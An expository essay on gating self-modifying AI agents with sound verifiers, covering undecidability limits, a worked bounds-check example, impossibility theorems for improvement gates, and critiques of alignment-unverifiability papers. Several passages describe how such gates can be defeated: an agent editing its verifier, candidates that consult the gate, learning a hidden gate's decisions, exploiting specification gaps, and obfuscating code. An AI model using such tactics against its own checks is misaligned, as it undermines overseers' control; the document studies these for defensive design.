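# Conservative three-valued verification as a gate on AI self-modification

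## Verifiers that may answer "unknown", and how one would gate self-modification

A self-modifying AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can rewrite its own code. One way to constrain such an agent would be to send every rewrite to a verifier, a program that examines other programs and returns one of three verdicts: proved safe, shown unsafe, or unknown. The agent would adopt a rewrite only if the verifier proved it safe, and would otherwise keep its old code.

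*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent whose self-modifications such a verifier could have gated. The agent began with an editing tool that could only show or overwrite whole files. Over 80 rounds, versions of the agent rewrote their own code and produced a tool that shows selected lines and replaces selected strings. That patch came with no proof. The system kept a new version if it compiled and could still edit code, and scored it on programming tasks. On SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, the best version solved 50.0 percent, compared with 20.0 percent for the original. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several other such agents, including Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools in the middle of a task.

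Suppose a verifier had to approve the line-viewing patch before the agent could use it. Someone would first have to state what the tool must never do, such as read past the end of the text it has loaded. The verifier would then have to prove that the tool never does this, whatever line numbers the language model gives it. A harmful patch could not pass merely by doing well on a benchmark. But the verifier would also answer "unknown" for some harmless patches, and the agent would lose them. Whether the scheme is worth having depends on how much capability the agent would lose this way, and on whether an agent that searches for better versions of itself would drift towards changes the verifier cannot judge.

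### Terms

The *gate* is the automatic procedure that decides whether the agent adopts a proposed modification. The *proposer* is whatever generates these modifications, usually the agent itself. The *specification* is the precisely stated property that a modified program must have before the gate accepts it.

A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "proved" when the property fails, and *complete* if it returns "proved" whenever the property holds. It returns *unknown* when its method can neither prove nor refute the property within its budget of time and memory. A conservative gate adopts only patches for which a sound verifier has proved the property. For such a gate, a mistaken "shown unsafe" matters much less than a mistaken "proved", because it makes the agent reject a good patch but doesn't let a bad one in.

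Writers use the word "sound" for different guarantees. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, say that a verification tool is sound if it misses no error of the kind it looks for, whereas a testing tool is sound if every error it reports is genuine. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, traces the confusion to the choice of what counts as a violation. If an analyzer wrongly classifies live code as unreachable, a style checker raises a false alarm (incompleteness), but an optimizing compiler deletes code that the program needs (unsoundness). Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call a gate on self-modification sound if it never accepts a change that fails to improve the agent. Such a gate could still accept a dangerous improvement. According to the manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness*, practical whole-program analyzers that aim at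 precision and scale are commonly unsound by deliberate engineering choice.

### Why some verdicts must be "unknown"

By Rice's theorem (Henry Gordon Rice, 1953), no program can correctly decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether that program has a given non-trivial behavioral property. A property is behavioral if it depends only on what a program does, not on its text, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

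The proof turns a supposed decider into a solution of the halting problem, the question whether a given program M ever stops, for which Alan Turing had shown that no general method exists. Take the property "reads outside its buffer at some point". Write a new program T that runs M silently and then, if M stops, reads outside the buffer. If M stops, T has the property. If M runs forever, T lacks it. A decider that examined the text of T would therefore settle whether M stops, which is impossible. For any other non-trivial property, let T finish by imitating some program that has the property. (If a program that silently runs forever already has it, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

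A verifier that always stops and whose definite verdicts are never wrong must therefore sometimes return "unknown", because otherwise it would be the decider that cannot exist. It must also return "unknown" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the right answers for them and obtain that same decider.

Møller and Schwartzbach prove that no analyzer can decide in general whether a program may fail, even among programs that halt on every input. Imposing a time limit on the patched program makes the question decidable, but Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that a checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole time limit on some programs. A faster checker must sometimes abstain or err. The next section applies these limits to agents that modify themselves.

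Commenters on the forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* pointed out that the theorem rules out a single method for all programs but does not prevent a proof about a particular one. For example, a program consisting only of "return 0" provably halts. The post had overread the theorem, concluding that one agent could not reliably establish anything of interest from another agent's source code. Proofs about particular programs matter for gating because the proposer chooses which programs to submit and may be able to write them in a form the verifier can handle.

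### A bounds check worked through

A toy version of the line-viewing tool shows how the three verdicts arise. The tool has loaded 100 lines of text into a buffer, `buf`, with positions 0 to 99. The language model asks for a first line `i` and a number `k` of further lines, and either request may be any integer. All versions of the patch begin in the same way:

```
if i < 0:   i = 0
if i > 99:  i = 99
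if k < 0:   k = 0
```

Each version then computes `last`, the position where the displayed passage ends, and reads `buf[last]`. The specification requires that `last` always be between 0 and 99.

The verifier uses interval analysis, a standard technique that Møller and Schwartzbach describe in detail. For each variable, it computes a lower and an upper bound that hold on every possible run. It bounds the sum of two variables by adding their lower bounds and, separately, their upper bounds. A condition such as `i > 99` narrows the range inside each branch, and where branches rejoin, the analysis takes the smallest range that covers both. After the three opening lines, `i` lies between 0 and 99 and `k` between 0 and infinity.

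| Variant | Code before the read | Range for `last` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `last = i + k`, then `if last > 99: last = 99` | 0 to 99 | proved |
| B | `last = i + k`, then `if last < 100: last = 100` | 100 to infinity | shown unsafe |
| C | `if k > 99 - i: k = 99 - i`, then `last = i + k` | 0 to 198 | unknown |

In variant A the sum may be arbitrarily large, but the check limits the range to 0–99, which lies inside the buffer. In variant B the comparison is reversed, so the whole computed range lies outside the buffer. Every run reaches the read, so every run breaks the specification.

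Variant C is safe because it trims `k` to at most `99 - i` before adding, so the sum cannot exceed 99. But the analysis keeps separate ranges for `i` and `k`, both 0 to 99, and does not record that a large `i` forces a small `k`. It therefore has to allow for `i = 99` and `k = 99` together, which gives the sum a range of 0 to 198. Part of that range lies inside the buffer and part outside, so the analysis can neither prove the read safe nor refute it. A relational analysis, which tracks facts about several variables together, would retain the inequality and prove variant C safe.

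With integers of unlimited size, A and C both compute the smaller of `i + k` and 99, but only one passes the gate. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (2022) reports that this brittleness regularly surprises users of incomplete analyzers. It adds that giving an analyzer more precise information about a program's inputs can even make it lose a proof that it had found with less precise information.

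### The trusted base

The verdict on variant A depends on those unlimited integers. On a machine whose integers wrap around at 32 bits, a request with `i = 1` and `k = 2147483647` makes the sum negative. The check `last > 99` does not catch a negative number, so the program reads far outside the buffer. Variant C, which the analysis could not prove safe, remains safe on that machine because it trims `k` before adding.

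The *trusted base* of a gate is the set of parts whose faults would void the guarantee: the checker, the logic it relies on (including its model of the programming language), the specification, the compiler and the hardware. With self-modification, the proposer must also be unable to change any of these parts, or the agent could obtain a "proved" verdict by editing the verifier.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own supporting code. The system scores candidates in a separate sandbox and keeps the scoring programs and hidden test data where the agent cannot reach them. Even so, two of the verifiers that the human operator had written were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. Those verifiers scored results rather than proving theorems, but a gate that requires proofs would fail in much the same way if its specification had a hole. Isolation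 prevents tampering with the specification but does not correct mistakes already in it.

### Safe, the same, or better

The bounds check is an example of a fixed safety property. A designer could instead require the new version to behave as the old one did, or to be better. These requirements differ greatly in difficulty.

A fixed safety property can be written down once and applied to every later version of the agent. It also has a useful asymmetry, which Pérez-Acle works out for a gatekeeper that must never let a program perform a forbidden operation. Running an unsafe program for long enough will expose the violation, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program.

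If a gate requires that behavior stay unchanged, nobody has to write a specification, because the old version serves as one. In the worst case, though, comparing the two versions is harder than a safety check. Pérez-Acle considers a program that takes one secret bit and asks whether its published output is the same for both values. He proves that no method can confirm every case of sameness and that no method can confirm every case of difference, since an observer cannot distinguish a run that has stopped publishing from one that is slow. If the program runs the agent's old code for one value of the bit and its new code for the other, this becomes the question of whether the two versions behave alike. In practice the comparison is often easier, because most patches are small and a checker can concentrate on the parts that differ. The larger drawback is that the requirement excludes anything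 new. It suits a patch that makes the agent faster or its code tidier, but a gate that imposed it would have rejected the line-viewing tool, which was meant to do something the old tool did not.

Zhang and colleagues named their system after an older design for a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. They consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. They give the example of an extra testing tool, which might help an agent built on one language model and confuse an agent built on another. The effect depends on the task and how the model was trained, and no one has a formula for it. Moser and colleagues accordingly allow for the possibility that no program can compute an agent's true performance.

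A designer need not use the same method to check all three demands. A gate could require proof of a safety property and use benchmarks to measure improvement, as Zhang and colleagues already do. An error in the benchmark would then reduce performance but leave the proved property intact. This combination is the most plausible form of the proposal, although it does not protect against anything the safety specification omits.

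Three established techniques could supply the proofs.

*Static analysis* uses a program's text to compute facts about all its possible runs, as the interval analysis did above. It needs no help from the proposer, so it fits most naturally with a fixed safety property.

*Proof-carrying code* requires the proposer to find and attach a formal proof that the code meets the specification. The gate only has to check the proof, which is mechanical and usually quick.

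*Translation validation* tries to prove that a program behaves the same way before and after a rewrite. Compiler researchers developed it to check each compilation separately instead of proving the whole compiler correct.

### Two ways of counting what is lost

The *unknown rate* is the share of submitted modifications that receive the verdict "unknown". The *missed-safe rate* takes only the modifications that do meet the specification, and is the share of those that the verifier fails to prove. The two can lie far apart. Suppose an agent submits ten patches, of which five meet the specification:

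| | Proved | Shown unsafe | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the specification | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Fails the specification | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The unknown rate is five in ten, or 50 percent. The missed-safe rate is one in five safe patches, or 20 percent. The gate looks obstructive in its logs but loses only one good patch, because the other four undecided patches deserved refusal. With the same verdicts, the missed-safe rate would be five in nine, about 56 percent, if all five undecided patches had met the specification, and zero if none had.

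Anyone running a gate can measure its unknown rate directly. Measuring the missed-safe rate also requires the right answers for the undecided cases, which nobody has for fresh patches, so the usual substitute is a test collection with known answers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the yearly Competition on Software Verification, whose 2026 edition ran 61 verifiers for C on a set of 36,402 tasks, each consisting of a program, a property and an expected result. The competition's scoring favors conservative answers. Under the 2024 rules, described in Beyer's *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, a confirmed proof of a correct program earns 2 points and an "unknown" earns none, while a false alarm loses 16 points and a false proof loses 32. Rates from such a collection may not carry over to an agent's patches to itself, which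 come from a different source and may be easier or harder to prove.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes gates by a false acceptance rate and a true positive rate, the chance that a safe modification is accepted. For a gate that adopts exactly the modifications its verifier proves safe, the missed-safe rate is one minus the true positive rate, and soundness means a false acceptance rate of zero. These rates count every modification equally. Given ten safe modifications, a verifier might prove the nine cosmetic ones safe and miss the one that would have doubled the agent's skill, and the missed-safe rate would be only 10 percent.

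### What to do with an unknown

The gate can hand an undecided patch to a stronger verifier. A relational analysis would settle variant C, but such precision takes a lot of computation. In the path-sensitive analyses that Møller and Schwartzbach describe, which keep separate records for different conditions, tracking *n* conditions can mean analyzing each statement in up to 2ⁿ contexts, although much of that work is usually redundant. Rice's theorem ensures that some patches stay undecided no matter how much computation is available.

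Alternatively, the gate can return the patch to the proposer for revision into a form the verifier can prove. For variant C, adding the line `if last > 99: last = 99` after the sum is enough. The line never changes the value of `last`, but it narrows the computed range to 0–99 and adds one comparison per request. The proposer could also leave the code unchanged and attach a proof, which here is just the observation that `k` is at most `99 - i`. In both cases a sound checker still decides whether the patch passes, so the gate stays automatic and conservative. However, the proposer has to do more work, and each exchange gives it information about what the verifier accepts, which becomes a hazard if the specification has a gap.

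A person can review the case. *Infinity Machine* has a similar rule with a different trigger, holding a self-modification for human review when the measured gain is suspiciously large. Moser and colleagues observe that their impossibility theorems do not bind a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is no longer a program that must always halt with an answer. It is also no longer automatic, and it works only as fast as its reviewers. Unless the reviewer produces a proof, the approval is a judgment that may be mistaken, and a patch admitted on that basis does not carry the verifier's guarantee.

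Refusing a patch when the verifier answers "unknown" is the only response that cannot admit a bad patch and needs no further computation or human review. A gate that rejected everything would be sound but useless, as both Meyer and Moser and colleagues note. Meyer adds that programmers lose patience with false alarms and stop using the analyzer. An automated proposer would submit another candidate, so a gate could remain usable at an unknown rate that no human team would tolerate, provided that enough useful patches still got through. Refusal also relies on the current version being acceptable. When the undecided patch is a repair, the agent keeps running with the fault.

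## What computability theory rules out

Rice's theorem covers every program, but its usual proof uses only programs that don't react to the verifier. An agent that proposes its own modifications may know the gate's code and write candidates that react to it. Moser and colleagues modeled this situation mathematically and proved that no gate that always halts can accept every improvement and nothing else. They also formalized their three main theorems in Lean, a program for checking formal proofs.

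### A gate that certifies improvement

In the model, an agent is any program a computer can run, such as a language model's weights together with the code that calls them. A finite string of bits can encode any such program, so each agent corresponds to a natural number *p*. On a given input, program *p* either produces an output or runs forever.

The gate is a program V that takes the numbers of the current agent *p* and of a candidate *q*, always halts, and outputs 1 (adopt *q*) or 0 (keep *p*). A conservative gate with three verdicts fits this description because it refuses a candidate on both "unknown" and "shown unsafe".

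The true score J(*p*) measures how good an agent is, and it may not be computable. For the main theorem, Moser and colleagues use a very simple score, which is 1 if program *p* halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A candidate *q* improves on *p* if J(*q*) > J(*p*). The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

Certifying improvement requires more than certifying safety. A fixed safety property concerns only the candidate, but to certify improvement the gate must establish something about both the candidate and the current agent, and the standard rises with every version it adopts. The first theorem still covers safety as a special case, because Moser and colleagues show that it holds for any score that depends only on a program's behavior and takes at least two comparable values. If the score is 1 for safe programs and 0 for unsafe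 ones, and the current agent is unsafe, then a candidate improves on the agent exactly when the candidate is safe.

### The candidate that runs the gate on itself

Suppose that some gate V is both sound and complete. Take a current agent *p* that outputs 0 on input 0, so that J(*p*) = 0, and consider this candidate *q*:

```
on input 0:
    run V(p, q)            (q is the number of this very program)
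    if V accepts:  output 0
    if V rejects:  output 1
```

The program *q* can refer to its own code by the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. For any computable recipe that turns one program's text into another program, there is a program that behaves exactly like the one the recipe produces from that program's text. Here the recipe takes a text *e* and produces the program "run V on *p* and *e*, then output the opposite of the verdict".

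Because V always halts, *q* does too. If V accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*, so V is unsound. If V rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is incomplete. Therefore, no gate that always halts can be both sound and complete.

The same trick works against a gate for a fixed safety property. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, give the example of a policy that forbids a program from writing to memory cells 0 to 511, which stand for the boot sector of a disk. A candidate could run the gate on its own code, write to the boot sector if the gate accepts it, and do nothing if the gate rejects it. A sound gate must reject this candidate, even though the candidate is then harmless.

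So the gate has failed to approve a safe program, but nobody wanted that program. An agent could attach the same clause to a useful patch, and a sound gate would have to refuse that too. Deleting the clause would remove the obstacle without making the patch less useful.

The main reply to the impossibility theorem, which Moser and colleagues make themselves, is that it is a worst-case result about gates that must handle every possible program. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but argue that a designer need not deal with arbitrary systems. The designer can start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them using a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. The designer can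 build infinitely many systems this way, all of which have the property.

One example from Melo and colleagues is a filter around a model that always halts. A judge program examines each output and replaces it with an approved default if it breaks the rules. The combined system then obeys the rules whatever the model does. Running the judge takes time, and the defaults may make the system less accurate. Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge as the main practical difficulty.

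The equivalent for a self-modifying agent would be a restricted language for writing patches. The impossibility theorem gives no information about how many useful patches such a language could express.

### Searchers, random gates and hidden gates

A gate would have an easier job if, rather than judging every candidate, it only had to pick one improvement from the proposer's list whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues call such a program a searcher, and they prove in their second theorem that it fails even when it can read the code that generates the list.

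The searcher fails on a list whose first entry is a candidate *q* and whose other entries are all the current agent *p*, which scores 0. The candidate *q* runs the searcher on this same list, outputs 0 if the searcher picks *q*, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is not an improvement on *p*. If the searcher does not pick *q*, then *q* is an improvement, so the searcher must return something, but every other entry is a copy of *p*, which is not an improvement on itself.

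Randomness does not help either. No gate that flips coins can accept every improvement with probability at least 2/3 and every non-improvement with probability at most 1/3, if it must halt however the coins fall. Such a gate would have only finitely many possible runs on any one pair of programs, so a deterministic program could simulate them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

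Hiding the gate's code helps in practice, because a proposer that cannot run the gate cannot write the self-consulting candidate directly. But the candidate still exists, so the universal guarantee is still false. Moser and colleagues add that secrecy becomes less effective as the proposer observes which candidates the gate accepts and learns to predict its decisions. A gate that stores earlier submissions has the same weakness, since in each state of its memory it is a fixed gate that some candidate defeats.

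Keeping a conservative gate's code secret matters less than these results may suggest. If the gate is sound, the self-consulting candidate can only make it refuse a good modification. Knowing the code helps a proposer get a bad modification accepted only if the trusted base contains a mistake that the proposer can find.

### What a proof checker must miss

A gate could require the proposer to attach a formal proof that the candidate improves on the current agent. The Gödel machine, after which Zhang and colleagues named their agent, has such a gate. Moser and colleagues show that this kind of gate misses infinitely many improvements.

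The argument depends on which sets a program can list. A set is *computably enumerable* if some program, left running forever, prints every member of the set and nothing else. The pairs (*p*, *q*) that a proof-checking gate would accept form such a set because a program can go through all possible proofs in order of length and print each pair for which it finds a valid proof.

No program can list all the true improvements. A candidate that outputs 1 improves on every agent that scores 0, including every agent that runs forever on input 0. Such a list would therefore give us a way to confirm that a program never halts. We can already confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

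The gate's list must omit infinitely many pairs that belong on it, for the same reason that a verifier must return "unknown" for infinitely many programs.

Under this score, an improvement lacks a proof only when the current agent *p* runs forever and the proof system cannot establish that it does. If the replacement *q* outputs 1, a record of its run proves it. If *p* halts with any other output, a record of that run proves that *p* scores 0. In that case a proof exists for every improvement on *p*, though the proposer still has to find it.

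The argument from the self-consulting candidate also fails here. The candidate can no longer determine that the gate has rejected it by running the gate once, because a refusal applies only to the attached proof. It would have to search all possible proofs of its own merit. A sound system contains no such proof, so the search never ends, *q* never outputs 1, and the gate correctly refuses it.

The enumerability argument also applies to a fixed safety property, but the misses then come from candidates whose safety can't be proved. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, a candidate can silently run another program M and violate the property only if M halts. This candidate is safe exactly when M runs forever, and for some such M the gate's proof system contains no proof of that. A proof-checking gate must therefore miss infinitely many safe candidates, even when everything about the current agent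 is known.

Rewriting the candidate can recover much of this loss, which sounds worse than losing a few improvements on broken agents. Hamlen and colleagues compare three ways of enforcing a policy: judging a program before it runs, monitoring it as it runs, and transforming it beforehand so that it cannot break the policy. Judging beforehand gives an exact answer for every program only when the policy is decidable. The boot-sector policy is undecidable, but a transformation can enforce it by inserting a check before every write that stops the program if the address lies between 0 and 511.

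The transformed program is provably safe. If the original was safe, the check never stops it, and the two versions differ only in running time. So a gate can fail to prove that infinitely many safe programs are safe, even though every safe behavior has a version it can prove safe. The line that made variant C of the bounds check provable had the same effect.

Runtime monitoring works when the monitor can recognize a forbidden step just before it happens. It does not work in general for a requirement that the program eventually respond to every request, because no particular moment of waiting breaks that rule. It also does not work in general for rules against leaking secrets, because those rules compare what a program does on different runs.

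### Time limits and drift

The impossibility theorems depend on programs being allowed to run for any length of time. In their third theorem, Moser and colleagues impose limits. The gate measures only what a program does within T steps, considers at most B proposals, and gives the proposer a limited time to generate each one. A searcher can then simulate everything, so it always halts, and it finds a candidate with a better measured score whenever the B proposals include one. The limits can vary from case to case as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

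The self-consulting candidate fails in this setting because it cannot finish within the T steps allowed for a nonzero score. To get the verdict on itself, it has to run the searcher, which simulates each candidate, including this one, for up to T steps. The candidate reaches the step limit before it has the verdict, so its measured score is 0 and the searcher correctly passes over it.

The restored guarantee covers only the measured score, which can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this happens at every step. The agent faces 2*k* tasks, and version *i* solves the first *i* of them immediately. It fails the last *i*. On the tasks in between it idles for T + 1 steps and then gives the right answer, which the gate never sees. For *k* = 3 there are six tasks and four versions:

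| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow correct answer and ruins another. A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all three updates, which leaves the agent with half its original ability. The construction does not require self-reference or a hostile proposer.

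A later test with a long enough time limit would expose the loss. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed limit for routine rounds and an occasional evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how fast an agent could drift if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these evaluations.

A proved safety property does not drift in this way, because every proof refers to the same specification and covers runs of any length. If a gate combined a safety proof with a benchmark, the properties checked only by the benchmark could still drift. All four versions in the table, for example, could have valid proofs that they never write to the boot sector.

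### Whether a guarantee can survive self-modification

Some writers draw much broader conclusions from these limits. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, derives the same result without assuming unlimited inputs. Checking a property can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case even in one fixed, finite environment, and the problem is undecidable over all finite environments taken together.

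A conservative gate gives up completeness from the start, so the trilemma does not rule it out. Agarwal states that any two of the three properties can be achieved together. One example is a family of tools that calculate bounds on a neural network's outputs and are sound and fast but incomplete.

Some of the arguments also assume that the verifier can only observe outputs. Agarwal illustrates the point with a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold. The classifier counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A verifier that tests finitely many inputs may test none between 0.04 and 0.06, in which case it cannot distinguish an aligned classifier with threshold 0.04 from a misaligned one with threshold 0.06. But a verifier that reads the program can find the threshold and compare it with 0.05.

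Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar assumption in proving that an evolving system can pass inspection at every stage while violating the property throughout. In that theorem, the verdict depends only on how the program behaves on finitely many inputs, and the program misbehaves on all the others. Gumbau Mezquita justifies the assumption by claiming that a verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a bounded part of a program's behavior. Interval analysis is a counterexample, since it proved variant A of the bounds check safe for infinitely many requests from a few lines of code. The theorem also requires the verifier to approve whenever everything it has observed is correct, which a conservative verifier would not do. The theorem is therefore a strong result about testing, but it does not apply to gates that require proofs.

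The paper claims that no algorithm can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a fixed computable rule that turns each program into its successor. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status, safe or unsafe, under this rule. The paper concludes that only systems whose behavior has stopped changing can be given lasting certification, and it no longer counts such systems as general.

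One of the theorem's three premises is that a program that never answers counts as unsafe. This is odd for a safety property, because a program that does nothing never writes to the boot sector. The proof works without this premise, as long as some behavior keeps its status under the rule and another does not.

Another premise is that the successor's behavior depends only on the current program's behavior, not on its code. Agents that edit their own source code may not satisfy this premise, and a gated agent generally will not, because a verifier may accept a patch to one program and reject the same patch to another that behaves identically but is written differently.

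The theorem's most important premise is that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, which assumes that no effective gate is in place. If an agent starts out safe, adopts a patch only when a sound verifier proves the patched program safe, and otherwise stays as it is, then every later version is safe too. The agent can keep changing its behavior indefinitely, and nobody has to predict which patches it will propose. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a rule restricted to permitted transformations can fall outside the theorem, though with less capacity for self-improvement.

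The conclusion about systems already known to be safe does not follow, even if all three premises hold. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it answers on every input, and the rule turns every program into one that answers on no input except possibly 0. No algorithm can decide which programs stay safe or stay unsafe under this rule, but only because no algorithm can decide which are safe to begin with. Once the current program is known to be safe, the question is trivial because its successor is always unsafe.

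For other rules, the question remains undecidable. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 on input 0, and its successor answers input 0 as the old program answered input 1. Even if we know the old program is safe, there is no general way to tell whether its successor will be. Whether safety can be predicted depends on the rule, which the designer can partly choose.

Gumbau Mezquita also warns of a period when the verifier is still examining a new version that is already acting. That happens only if the new version starts before the verdict. In the paper's model, an algorithm can compute the new version's code from the current program, so a verifier can examine that code before it runs. With a gate, the old version keeps running during the examination.

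Another of the paper's arguments is that if a second AI supervises the first, a third must supervise the second, and the series never ends in a certified supervisor. This argument assumes that every supervisor is a general, self-modifying system. A proof checker can be a small program that never changes, so its designers need to establish its correctness only once. The problem returns if the agent is also allowed to rewrite the checker, because the old checker would then have to prove the new one sound.

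## What theory says it costs to refuse the unproved

Even when every safe behavior can be produced by a program that the gate can prove safe, that program may be longer, slower or harder to find than the one the agent would otherwise have written. Theorems about program length and program analysis set some limits on these disadvantages, but none gives a figure for a real agent.

### Longer programs

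In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved a theorem about programming languages in which every program halts, such as a language whose loops must fix their number of repetitions before they start. In any such language that can express infinitely many functions, some functions need programs far longer than their shortest equivalents in an unrestricted language. For any computable limit on the longer length, such as a thousand times the shorter length or its square, some function needs a program that exceeds it.

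Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, give a short proof that starts from an endless, computer-generated list of programs in the restricted language. Only finitely many programs have any given length, so the list contains longer and longer ones, and striking out entries can make the lengths grow as fast as one likes. To get a factor of a thousand, one strikes out entries until, for every *k*, the *k*th remaining entry has more than 1,000*k* characters. One then writes a program in the unrestricted language that regenerates the thinned list, finds the *k*th entry and runs it.

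The new program computes the same function as that entry, but its text contains only the list generator, an interpreter and the number *k*. If the generator and interpreter together take 10,000 characters, then for *k* = 20,000 the new program has 10,005 characters, while the entry has more than 20 million.

The proof needs a list of programs that are already as short as the restricted language allows. With padded programs the result would be trivial, since anyone can lengthen a program by adding useless instructions. The list can be generated because every program in the language halts. A procedure runs each program on more and more inputs, compares its outputs with those of every shorter program, and prints it once it has differed from each of them at least once. The list therefore contains exactly the programs that have no shorter equivalent. This method fails in an unrestricted language,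 because a program may never halt and the comparison may never finish. Since the list contains only shortest programs, no program in the restricted language computes the same function as the 20-million-character entry in fewer characters.

A gate defines a language of this kind if it always halts and accepts only programs that it can prove halt on every input. The agent would then sometimes have to write a vastly longer program to get the same function past the gate. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) explains that programs in the unrestricted language can be shorter because a proof outside the program can establish that it halts, so the program's own form need not guarantee it. In its example, a program goes through the theorems of a formal system until it finds one of a required kind, and the program's text is short however long the search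 takes.

Proof-carrying code uses this by keeping the proof separate from the program, but Blum's theorem still applies. A gate can also recognize a program together with its proof, so for any computable factor, there are functions for which the two together must be longer than the shortest program alone by at least that factor.

The theorem has little bearing on useful programs. It selects functions by their position on a list, and nothing suggests that anyone would want to compute them. The short programs also save no time, because they first regenerate the list and then run the long program through an interpreter. Hartmanis and Hopcroft remark that programmers can compute the functions that arise in practice with simple nested loops and lose little speed. Blum's theorem does rule out a guarantee that the provable version of a program will always have a reasonable length.

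### Equivalent programs with different verdicts

Variants A and C of the bounds check computed the same position in the text, but interval analysis could prove only variant A safe. Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, in *Analyzing Program Analyses* (2015), study this effect through the completeness class of an analysis, which is the set of programs for which the analysis always reaches the most precise conclusion it can express. For intervals, that conclusion is the smallest range containing all the values that occur. Two programs can compute the same function even though only one of them belongs to the class.

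The simplest example uses an analysis that records only whether each value is positive, negative or zero. With `y = 2` and `z = 3`, the analysis proves that `x = y * z` is positive, because the product of two positive numbers is positive. It cannot prove this for `x = y * (z - 1) + y`, which also equals 6. A positive number minus 1 may be zero or positive, so the analysis cannot record a single sign for `z - 1`.

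Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, in *Abstract Extensionality* (2020), give an example with two loops:

```
P:  x = 10                  Q:  x = 10
    while x > 0:                while x > 1:
        x = x - 1                   x = x - 2
```

Both programs end with `x = 0`. In P, interval analysis finds that `x` stays between 0 and 10 and that the loop ends only when `x` is at most 0, so the final value must be 0. In Q, `x` takes only the even values from 10 down to 0, but the analysis records the whole range from 0 to 10. Q's loop ends when `x` is at most 1, so the analysis narrows the final value only to 0 or 1. If the specification requires 0, the gate accepts P and returns "unknown" for Q, even though Q runs its loop five times and P runs its loop ten times. An agent trying to make its code faster would therefore be unable to replace P with Q.

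Giacobazzi and colleagues trace the loss in such loops to gaps among the values a variable actually takes. The range includes the values in those gaps, so the loop's condition lets through a value that never occurs. A finer analysis can sometimes help. In another of their programs, one variable counts down from 9 to 0 while a second counts up from 0. Interval analysis gives no upper limit for the second variable, but an analysis that also tracks sums and differences of pairs of variables shows that it ends at exactly 9.

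No useful analysis is precise for every program. Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that an analysis has this precision only if it discards no information or answers "don't know" to everything. They also prove that, for any other analysis, no program can list all the programs on which the analysis is precise (its completeness class), or all those on which it is not. A designer therefore has no general test for whether an "unknown" comes from a real fault in the code or from the way someone wrote it.

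They do supply rules that can prove membership for some programs, and a gate could use them. If an analysis is precise for a program and can express the required property exactly, its failure to prove the property means that the property does not hold. The gate could then change the verdict from "unknown" to "shown unsafe". This would not admit any more patches, but the operator would know that the gate had not refused a safe one.

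### Making code hard or easy to judge

Programmers sometimes obfuscate code deliberately, rewriting it so that others cannot easily analyze it. Bruni and colleagues describe a method for doing this to any program, and prove that it works against a broad class of analyses that includes intervals. Applied to the one-line program `x = x + 1`, it gives:

```
if x == 1 or x == 3:
    if not (x == 1 or x == 3):
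        y = 2
        x = 0
    else:
        x = x + 1
else:
    x = x + 1
```

The inner condition contradicts the outer one, so the two lines that set `y` and `x` never run. If `x` starts as 1 or 3 and `y` as 0, then `x` ends as 2 or 4 and `y` stays 0. But interval analysis represents the possible starting values of `x` as the range from 1 to 3, which includes 2. It therefore treats the dead lines as reachable, and computes that `x` ends between 0 and 4 and `y` between 0 and 2.

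The reverse transformation is harder. Bruni and colleagues prove that for many analyses, including sign analysis, no algorithm can turn every program on which the analysis is imprecise into an equivalent program on which it is precise. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because the analysis always finishes, and on the rewritten program it would find the end unreachable exactly when the original program never halts.

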